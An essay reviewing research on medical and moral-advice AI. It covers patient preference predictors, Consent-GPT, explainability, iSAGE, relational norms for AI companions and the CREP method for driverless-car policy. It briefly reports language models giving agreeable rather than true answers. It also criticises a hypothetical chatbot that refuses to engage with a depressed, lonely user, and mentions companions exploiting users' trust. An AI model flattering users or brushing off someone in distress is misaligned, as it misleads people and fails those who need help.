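The P4 team points out that its tool could also learn from interviews and questionnaires, and that many small clues might together reveal what someone values. This is a reasonable answer to half of the dilemma, because a family could learn something from a hundred messages about independence even if none of them mentions a ventilator. But the team's own example of a good reason from P4 is a 1990 email in which a man says he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. A search tool could simply show the family that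 email. The better design may be a language model that has to cite the passages it relies on, so that relatives can check them.

Old writings can also mislead. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko's commentary *Keeping the humans in the loop* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2025) describes Stephan, a confused patient with a badly infected foot whose doctor is considering amputation. Seventeen years ago he wrote online that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. He stopped posting five years ago and began confiding in his support worker, Emily, who told him about advances in prosthetics. Two years ago his first grandchild was born, which gave him new purpose. A P4 trained on his posts would have no information about Emily or the grandchild. The P4 team suggests that P4 could be more up to date than relatives, but that depends on the patient continuing to write.

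Training P4 also raises privacy concerns, since it could involve going through years of private messages. The P4 team responds that patients can give permission in advance, and that hospitals can run the model on their own computers without sending data to a company. Local computers address the risk of leaks, but not the lack of consent from the friends and relatives who wrote the other half of the messages. Giving permission in advance also takes the same forethought as an advance directive, which most people never complete. For patients who haven't given permission, the 2024 paper lists four options: asking relatives for permission, using only public material, going ahead without consent, or not using P4. It doesn't choose between them, but says that early use should follow existing law and ethical standards. Marchegiani's search tool would be worse for privacy, as Marchegiani admits, because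 it would show the family exactly what the patient wrote.

The last worry is that P4 would push relatives aside. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko argue that human surrogates remain necessary because they sometimes understand a patient's values better than anyone could from a record. They also fear that doctors will become more paternalistic if they consult P4 and leave out the people close to the patient. They want the conversation to include family, friends and support workers such as Emily. Other critics add that relatives may find it hard to dispute a numerical prediction.

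The P4 team agrees that relatives should stay involved, and says families could decline to use P4 unless the patient had wanted it. They think relatives' disagreement with P4 could be useful, because it would make them explain their reasons and might show that money or their own feelings had influenced them. They cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

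Cordeiro and Kirjanenko have the stronger argument when a relative or friend knows the patient well. Formal authority to overrule P4 is of little use to an exhausted husband if the doctor believes P4. The case for P4 is much stronger for patients who have nobody, because the alternative is to decide without any personal information.

Marco Annoni's objection would apply even if P4's predictions were always right. As Marchegiani summarises it, autonomy means taking part in decisions, so an inference from someone's emails cannot replace an act of choosing. Unlike S, a patient who signed up for P4 and selected its training data would have made such a choice.

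Doctors had six months to consider S's case, but they often have only hours to make a decision. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that designers must make these tools suitable for urgent decisions, such as those in intensive care after a severe brain injury.

### Consent-GPT

The group has also considered using AI with patients who can decide for themselves. In *Consent-GPT*, published online in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in October 2023, Allen, Earp and colleagues ask whether a language model could help obtain consent for surgery.

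Consent to surgery usually takes two conversations. In the first, the patient and surgeon discuss the options and the patient decides in principle to have the operation. In the second, someone explains the procedure and its risks, and the patient signs a form. British surgeons often leave the second conversation to a junior doctor, and it is the only part Allen and colleagues would hand to AI. Junior doctors are often badly prepared for this conversation. In one study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had taken consent without knowing enough about the risks.

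In the paper's example, Jane has decided to have her fallopian tubes tied. She can question an app called Consent-GPT at any time in the weeks before the operation. The app sends a transcript to her and her doctor, who deals with anything the app could not resolve and confirms her consent on the day of surgery. If it is unclear whether she understands, is acting freely or is capable of deciding, the surgeon has to assess this. Allen and colleagues also want the app's accuracy formally tested before any hospital uses it.

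A simulated conversation in the paper shows how important the surgeon's check is. Jane tells the app that she isn't sure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her partner and perhaps to a doctor or counsellor. This is kind advice, but Jane may be under pressure, and the surgeon needs to know. Either the app must flag such remarks or the surgeon must read the whole transcript, which would take some of the time the app was meant to save.

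The treating doctor is still ultimately responsible for ensuring that consent is valid, but Allen and colleagues think developers should share liability when a flaw in the software harms a patient. They doubt that a language model could recognise when a question is too difficult and ask for help, as a junior doctor is expected to do. Some courts would not allow a doctor to delegate the consent process at all. In *Shinal v Toms*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found a neurosurgeon's consent process invalid because he had left part of the explanation to an assistant.

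In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) tested British public opinion by showing 376 people the same conversation about gallbladder surgery and telling them that the patient had spoken to the surgeon, a junior doctor or Consent-GPT.

| Measure | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that consent was valid | 97.6% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
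| Would be satisfied with the process | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
| Support for suing over a complication the patient knew about (median, 0–100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Support for suing over a complication nobody mentioned (median, 0–100) | 75 | 71 | 81 |

Most people thought that consent through the app counted as consent, but many of them would not have liked it. The app scored lower than the doctor, even though its patient had two weeks to ask questions and the doctor's patient had ten minutes on the morning of the operation. The extra time complicates the comparison, but it should have helped the app.

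*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomised trial in which patients could ask GPT-3 questions before an X-ray examination of their heart arteries. They understood the risks better than patients who had the usual talk with a doctor, and were about as satisfied. Such trials are still rare, and *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a narrative review, found that most of the evidence on language models in surgical consent comes from simulations and document analyses.

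### Does a medical AI have to explain itself?

Neither P4 nor Consent-GPT could show exactly how it reached an answer. In *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, Savulescu and his co-authors argue that this matters less than many people suppose, because "what matters most is justification, not explanation". They say doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin and statins without understanding how these drugs help, because trials showed that they worked. Similarly, good evidence that an AI system serves goals the patient shares would justify using it, even if nobody could follow its calculations.

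Statins are a poor example, because chemists found them by looking for substances that block a known step in the body's production of cholesterol. Aspirin is a better one, and the general point is sound, because a doctor who refused every treatment with an unknown mechanism would harm patients.

By contrast, the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that doctors who cannot understand an AI system's decision cannot explain it to their patients, who then cannot make an informed choice. Some writers conclude that patients have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning, and others that hospitals should use only systems that people can interpret. Savulescu and his co-authors doubt that language models can meet this second demand.

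Two cases in their own paper show why it helps to look inside an AI system. One algorithm selected American patients for extra care by using past medical spending as a measure of need. Black patients had used fewer services than equally sick white patients, so it underestimated their needs. Knowing what the algorithm measured explains the error and suggests how to fix it. In the other case, the developers of Google's skin disease app validated the underlying model on 4,146 samples, only one of which came from a person with the darkest skin type. A good average score would be almost no evidence of how well the app worked for such patients. Savulescu and his co-authors accept that explanation helps to predict when a system will work. They also want doctors to know which goals a system pursues, because one that ranks cancer treatments by length of life may be wrong for a patient who cares more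 about quality of life. So they reject the demand to understand a system's calculations, but not every demand for reasons.

Patients seem to want explanations. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites a hospital survey in 43 countries that found a clear preference for explainable AI under a doctor's supervision. If justification depends partly on values that patients endorse, as Savulescu and his co-authors say, then a patient's wish to understand a recommendation should count too, although the survey doesn't prove that patients are right to want this.

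Their view works best for tools that doctors can test against later events, such as a scan reader whose diagnoses a biopsy can confirm. It works less well for P4, because nobody can confirm its answer about S. That answer is supposed to reflect her own values, and her family needs to see the reasons for it to know whether it does. The P4 team warns against holding a computer to a higher standard than relatives, who often can't explain their guesses either. But a family can ask a relative when S said something and whether she was joking. They could check P4's answer this way only if it showed them which of her words it was based on.

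### AI in emergency care

Savulescu's emergency care project, which runs until February 2027, deals with decisions that emergency doctors must make with almost no time and often very little knowledge of the patient, such as whom to treat first and when to stop resuscitation. According to NUS, the project covers four uses of AI. Three are decision aids for cardiac arrest that SingHealth, a public healthcare group in Singapore, is developing. The fourth is a more speculative system that would use generative AI to combine existing ethical guidance and write new guidance.

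The researchers plan to review the law and philosophy on the subject and find out how much doctors, patients and the public trust these systems. They will then combine the results using CREP, the method of adjusting public judgments and ethical theories to each other, and recommend policies. NUS expects the study to be the first in the world on attitudes to using AI in decisions to limit or withdraw emergency care. Its project description contains no findings.

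Cardiac arrest is also a hard case for the view that good results are enough to justify using an AI system. If the system predicts that a patient will not survive and the doctors therefore stop resuscitation, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. A hospital could collect years of such results without learning how many of those patients might have lived. To find out, researchers would need cases in which doctors continued despite the prediction.

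## Moral advice, norms for human–AI relationships, and public judgment

### A model of one's own values

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), including Savulescu, Earp and Voinea, propose a model similar to P4 called iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"). Its users could correct its mistakes, whereas the patients P4 would serve cannot. Nobody has built iSAGE, and the paper makes only a theoretical case for it.

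Users would choose the material used to train iSAGE, such as their reflections on moral questions, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. Users could also connect their calendar, email or bank account, since how people act is also evidence of their values. When a user asked for advice, iSAGE would describe what kind of person the user seemed to be, based on this material, and what such a person would probably choose. It would also state how confident it was and which factors led to the answer, so that the user could disagree.

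In the paper's example, Alex cares about family and loyalty, but her new job involves long hours and frequent travel. Using her calendar and email, iSAGE could point out that she is visiting her parents less often and suggest video calls before her next trips. It could also tell her that over the past year her career seems to have become more important to her than family. iSAGE is meant to prompt Alex to consider whether she has neglected her parents or her priorities have changed, and to leave the answer to her.

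Suppose an environmentalist is deciding whether to fly to see relatives who live far away. If an AI applied a single moral theory, say utilitarianism, it would weigh the emissions against the happiness the visit would bring, and would give anyone else in her position the same answer. iSAGE would instead tell her how she had settled similar conflicts before. Giubilini and Savulescu proposed in 2018 that users enter their own principles, but people's values change, and people don't always know what their values are. Lara and Deckers proposed a "Socratic" assistant that would question users and expose weak arguments, but it would rely only on what users said about themselves.

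The environmentalist's past decisions in such conflicts do not tell her whether she should fly. This matters more when a person's record is bad. If a manager has promoted men over better-qualified women for ten years, iSAGE could correctly report that someone with this record would choose the man again. The authors hope that seeing such a pattern would prompt people to change, and it might if the manager believed in equal treatment. But if he openly thinks that women make poor leaders, iSAGE would have no conflict between his words and conduct to point out. The authors also suggest that users could consult models of people they admire, such as Peter Singer, but this would help only if the manager wanted Singer's opinion.

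The underlying language model might make things worse. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how training models to match users' beliefs has led them to give agreeable answers instead of true ones.

iSAGE's proposers worry that it could weaken people's judgment. Users might stop trusting their own view of themselves, or come to fit the model's description because they had read it. An environmentalist who learned how far she had fallen short might give up. *Rage against the authority machines* argues that deferring to a machine on moral questions is a poor way to gain moral knowledge and a failure to do one's part in the moral community. It favours iSAGE and Socratic assistants because they leave the reasoning to the user.

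Whether users would do that reasoning is an empirical question. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people's trust in AI advice depended on how well its style suited the severity of the situation. Someone could therefore accept bad advice because it had the right tone. iSAGE's stated reasons would be only a partial safeguard, because the model would generate them too, and they might not be what produced the advice. Yuxin Liu, who joined EARP Lab in 2026, wrote a doctoral thesis on how people are likely to respond to artificial moral advisers.

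### Does help from AI cheapen moral improvement?

Critics of doping and study drugs argue that achievements are valuable because they come from people's own effort and ability, so a drug that replaces the effort makes the achievement less valuable. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (2024), Gordon, Cheung and colleagues including Savulescu and Earp ask whether the same is true of becoming a better person.

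In one example, Alison and Beth both lose their tempers, hold grudges and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years improving her character, while Beth takes a pill that immediately gives her exactly the same character. Gordon and colleagues accept that Beth's achievement may be worth less, but they consider such pills unrealistic. More plausible aids include psychedelic drugs combined with therapy, empathy training in virtual reality, and Socratic AI. These would work only for people who also reflected and practised, since a Socratic assistant, for example, can't help someone who ignores its questions.

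By this standard, whether Alex deserves credit depends on how she uses iSAGE. If she notices the pattern and visits her parents instead of taking a business trip, she deserves the credit. If she has software schedule the calls and write the birthday messages, her parents hear from her more often, but she has done little to earn credit.

In a further reply, about cases in which AI makes improvement easy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that praise may depend on a commitment to a worthwhile goal that requires sacrifice, rather than on effort. They draw on earlier work that Savulescu co-wrote. For example, a man who instantly decides to look after his mother instead of joining the French Resistance has given up something important and may deserve praise for it.

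But this reply also counts in Beth's favour, because by taking the pill she gives up everything she would have gained from cheating. If commitment is enough, the difference between a pill and a Socratic assistant matters much less than the paper suggests. The paper also mentions a blunter argument for the pill, that other people would suffer during the years Alison took to improve.

### What people owe each other, and what changes with AI

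People expect different things from a moral adviser, a friend and a shop assistant. Earp and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. In their model, human relationships serve four functions:

- **Care:** meeting someone's needs without expecting repayment.
- **Transaction:** exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what.
- **Hierarchy:** coordinating people who have unequal authority.
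- **Mating:** finding and keeping sexual or romantic partners.

Each type of relationship calls for some of these functions and discourages others. Parents owe young children care and have authority over them, while close friends care for each other and usually avoid keeping track of who owes what. People therefore judge the same behaviour differently in different relationships. They condemn a parent for not feeding a hungry child much more harshly than a restaurant owner for not feeding a customer who can't pay. In earlier research on Americans, Earp and others found that these norms predicted moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

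An AI tutor's role combines authority with care, so it should sometimes keep students working when they would rather stop. An AI sales agent can openly promote its company's products because people expect a seller to want their money. An AI companion that did the same would exploit its user's trust, since people expect a companion to put their needs first.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, refuses to discuss their personal life and suggests they look for other resources. If the chatbot screens people for mental health problems in a wellness app, this is a serious failure, because the user came to it for this kind of help. If it is a maths tutor, Earp and colleagues think the reply could seem like a sensible limit. The student might feel frustrated or embarrassed, but would find the refusal easier to understand.

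Still, it is a poor reply even for a maths tutor. A good human teacher would make sure the student knew whom to contact, but wouldn't offer therapy. An AI's role affects how much help it should give, but any AI that talks to people should respond properly to signs that someone is in danger.

Some norms of human relationships don't carry over to AI because they depend on both sides having needs. Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems and their near successors are not conscious and have no welfare, so a user can comfort a companion that claims to be sad but can't make it feel better. If the user feels indebted to the companion and repays it with money or personal information, the company that runs it benefits. An AI supervisor can give instructions but arguably can't take moral responsibility for them, which real authority may require.

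The company's role also has no close human equivalent. Earp and colleagues compare the company to parents who hire a nanny. Parents who have to let the nanny go still care how the child copes, but a company that changes or withdraws a companion may not care how the user copes. After an update, the companion app Replika stopped responding to sexual advances. Some users said the change had damaged their relationship with the companion, and some said it had harmed the companion itself. Frequent reminders that a companion doesn't really care might upset users, but users may reveal more without them.

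### Testing these expectations

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine the world in ten years. Participants rated how the two parties should behave in seven relationships, including those between friends, romantic partners, and teacher and student. Depending on the condition, either both parties were human or one was a superintelligent AI.

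Survey participants often resisted applying norms of care and romance to relationships with AI. They wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the human was the student and the AI was the teacher. Some norms did carry over, such as the rejection of romance between teacher and student. The survey is good evidence that people don't simply apply the norms of human relationships to AI, but its use of the word "superintelligent" may have made participants more protective of human authority than they would be with a homework app.

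Calling an AI adviser "personal" may do little to make people expect it to take their side. *Whose agent are you?* reports two experiments, with 492 participants in total, on advice about dividing money. People expected human advisers to favour the person they were advising, and algorithms to recommend a more equal split even if that person got less. The second experiment described some advisers as personal and others as institutional. Participants expected a personal human adviser to take the advisee's side, but still expected a personal algorithm to be impartial. That expectation could leave people poorly prepared for an AI that steers them towards its maker's products.

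People who use AI companions are less sure what to expect. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) wondered whether loyalty and exclusivity could apply to an AI partner, and most had no clear idea of their relationship's future.

Earp and colleagues also fear that endlessly patient AI will make people less tolerant of one another. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, some participants wanted future human partners to be obedient or to give them as much emotional support as the AI did. Their accounts can't show whether the AI created these expectations or appealed to people who already had them. The study also found signs that AI companions can help people develop social skills. Behaviour towards AI doesn't always carry over to people. Earp and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which politeness towards digital assistants had no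 effect on politeness towards people.

The relational approach implies that general values such as honesty and helpfulness are not enough for AI alignment, because developers also need to know a system's role to judge whether it is behaving well. Earp and colleagues suggest that companies publicly state each system's intended role, and they propose regular surveys to check whether users see it the same way. They think the European Union's AI Act is too coarse because it sorts systems mainly by area of use. For example, an AI tutor for young children may need safeguards against emotional dependence, whereas one for adults may mainly need to be transparent and widely available.

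Users don't keep to the roles companies choose for their chatbots. Manoli, Pauketat and Ladak (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. People used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. A general-purpose model would therefore have to infer its role from the conversation, and that role can change in a single message, such as when a maths student mentions being depressed.

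### CREP and the driverless car

Developers can learn from surveys which norms people hold, but not whether those norms are good. The group's method for getting from public judgments to policy is CREP, which Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane introduced with a case about AI in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021). Because Gyngell is a co-author, the paper is also the clearest joint work on AI by Oxford and MCRI, though it predates Savulescu's move to Singapore.

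The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect moral judgments from a large and representative group.
2. They screen out unreliable answers, such as those that change with a person's mood or the wording of the question. Where possible, they also check whether people act as they say they would.
3. Where feasible, smaller groups of citizens discuss the issue to clarify the judgments and the principles behind them.
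4. Policymakers, advised by ethicists and other experts, compare the remaining judgments with several moral theories and existing guidelines.
5. They recommend the policy with the broadest support from both, and the democratic process decides.

CREP adapts John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises both judgments and principles until the two agree. The original version of CREP does not revise ethical theories, because policymakers can't wait for philosophers to settle their disputes. In a later article, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu allows either the theories or the judgments to be revised, but admits that it is "not exactly clear how we decide which to modify".

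The screening step can go wrong. Savulescu and colleagues note that fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of those who receive that diagnosis do. They take this as a conflict between what women say and what they do. But women who would continue the pregnancy may be less likely to have the test, so the two figures may describe different groups.

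For driverless cars, Savulescu and colleagues used the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues that collected over 40 million data points on whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Volunteers were disproportionately young men, but the main preferences hardly varied with age, sex, income or politics. Savulescu's team therefore treated these preferences as reliable and compared some of them with three theories. Kantians, in their account, refuse to trade one person's rights for another's benefit. Utilitarians maximise well-being. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. The preference about disability comes from a separate study.

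| Public preference | Kantians | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Result under CREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Reject | Support | Support | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young over the old | Reject | Support | Probably support when the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women over men | Reject | Reject | Reject | Disregard |
| Save non-disabled over disabled people | Reject | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disability | Needs more evidence and deliberation |

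The Kantian column follows a German government commission, which ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The authors side with the public on whether the number of lives saved should matter, citing a study in which 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives over one and two preferred to toss a coin.

Savulescu and colleagues oppose letting buyers choose their own car's settings. In earlier research, 76% of participants said they preferred cars that would save the most lives, but they were more willing to buy one that protected its passengers. If everyone bought cars that did so, more people would die.

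### What CREPSING studies

CREPSING applies CREP mainly to genomics, not to AI. According to NUS, one programme involved in CREPSING plans to recruit a million Singaporeans for precision medicine, which tailors treatment to people's genes and circumstances. Another develops expensive new cell therapies. The researchers want evidence from Singapore because most research on the ethics of such technologies comes from North America, Europe and Australia.

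The project is connected to AI through Danni Yang, a research fellow who contributes to Savulescu's CREP programme and also studies how people judge artificial agents. But the group's current plan to use CREP for AI policy is part of the separate project on emergency care.

### When public judgment is wrong

One objection to CREP is that widely held moral views can be terrible. Many people once believed in white supremacy and the subordination of women. Participants in the Moral Machine weren't asked whether they would rather save members of their own ethnic group, but smaller studies have found that some people discriminate by race, class or disability. Singer concludes that it would be best to forget our judgments about particular cases.

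Savulescu and colleagues reply that moral theories also depend on intuitions, those of a few philosophers, whose judgments can also change with the wording of a question. They add that ignoring the public would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few", and that in a democracy, public support is a reason in a policy's favour, though not a decisive one. CREP excludes any preference that all reasonable theories reject, however popular.

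This is a good reply for sex and ethnicity, but policymakers could have rejected those preferences using the theories alone. Public judgment makes the most difference when the theories disagree, which is also when prejudice is hardest to detect. Disability is an example, because people without disabilities tend to misjudge what life with one is like. The authors admit they have no "ready recipe" for such conflicts. They suggest giving more weight to theories that fit the public's views, but this could reintroduce the prejudice.

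Agreement between theories can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which people who didn't know what position they would occupy often chose as utilitarians would. If contractualism usually leads to utilitarian answers, the two theories shouldn't count as independent support for a policy.

CREPSING faces a further difficulty because it aims for policies justified by Singaporean values. In 2021 Savulescu and colleagues preferred to rely mainly on theories that had survived long philosophical criticism, and warned that relying on popularity alone could lead to accepting harmful views. If the researchers take both the judgments and the principles from the same public, minorities will have less protection.

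Earp and colleagues base their recommendations on assumptions about benefit and harm that they expect most readers to share, rather than treating existing norms as automatically right. This still relies on common opinion, but that is fairly safe when the conclusion is that companies shouldn't manipulate lonely people.

Romantic companions are a harder case. Policymakers could cite the public's resistance as a reason to restrict them, but some of that resistance may be prejudice, since *The Fragility of AI Companionship* describes widespread stereotypes of these relationships as deviant or pathological. Users' own judgments may also be unreliable. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that people can't take their moral responses to social AI at face value, because its makers design it to evoke them. A company's design choices may lead a user to believe that a companion deserves loyalty. Checking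 for the effects of mood and wording wouldn't reveal this, because the user might give the same answer every time. Researchers would also have to study how the product encourages attachment, and whether users still hold the belief once they know how it does so.
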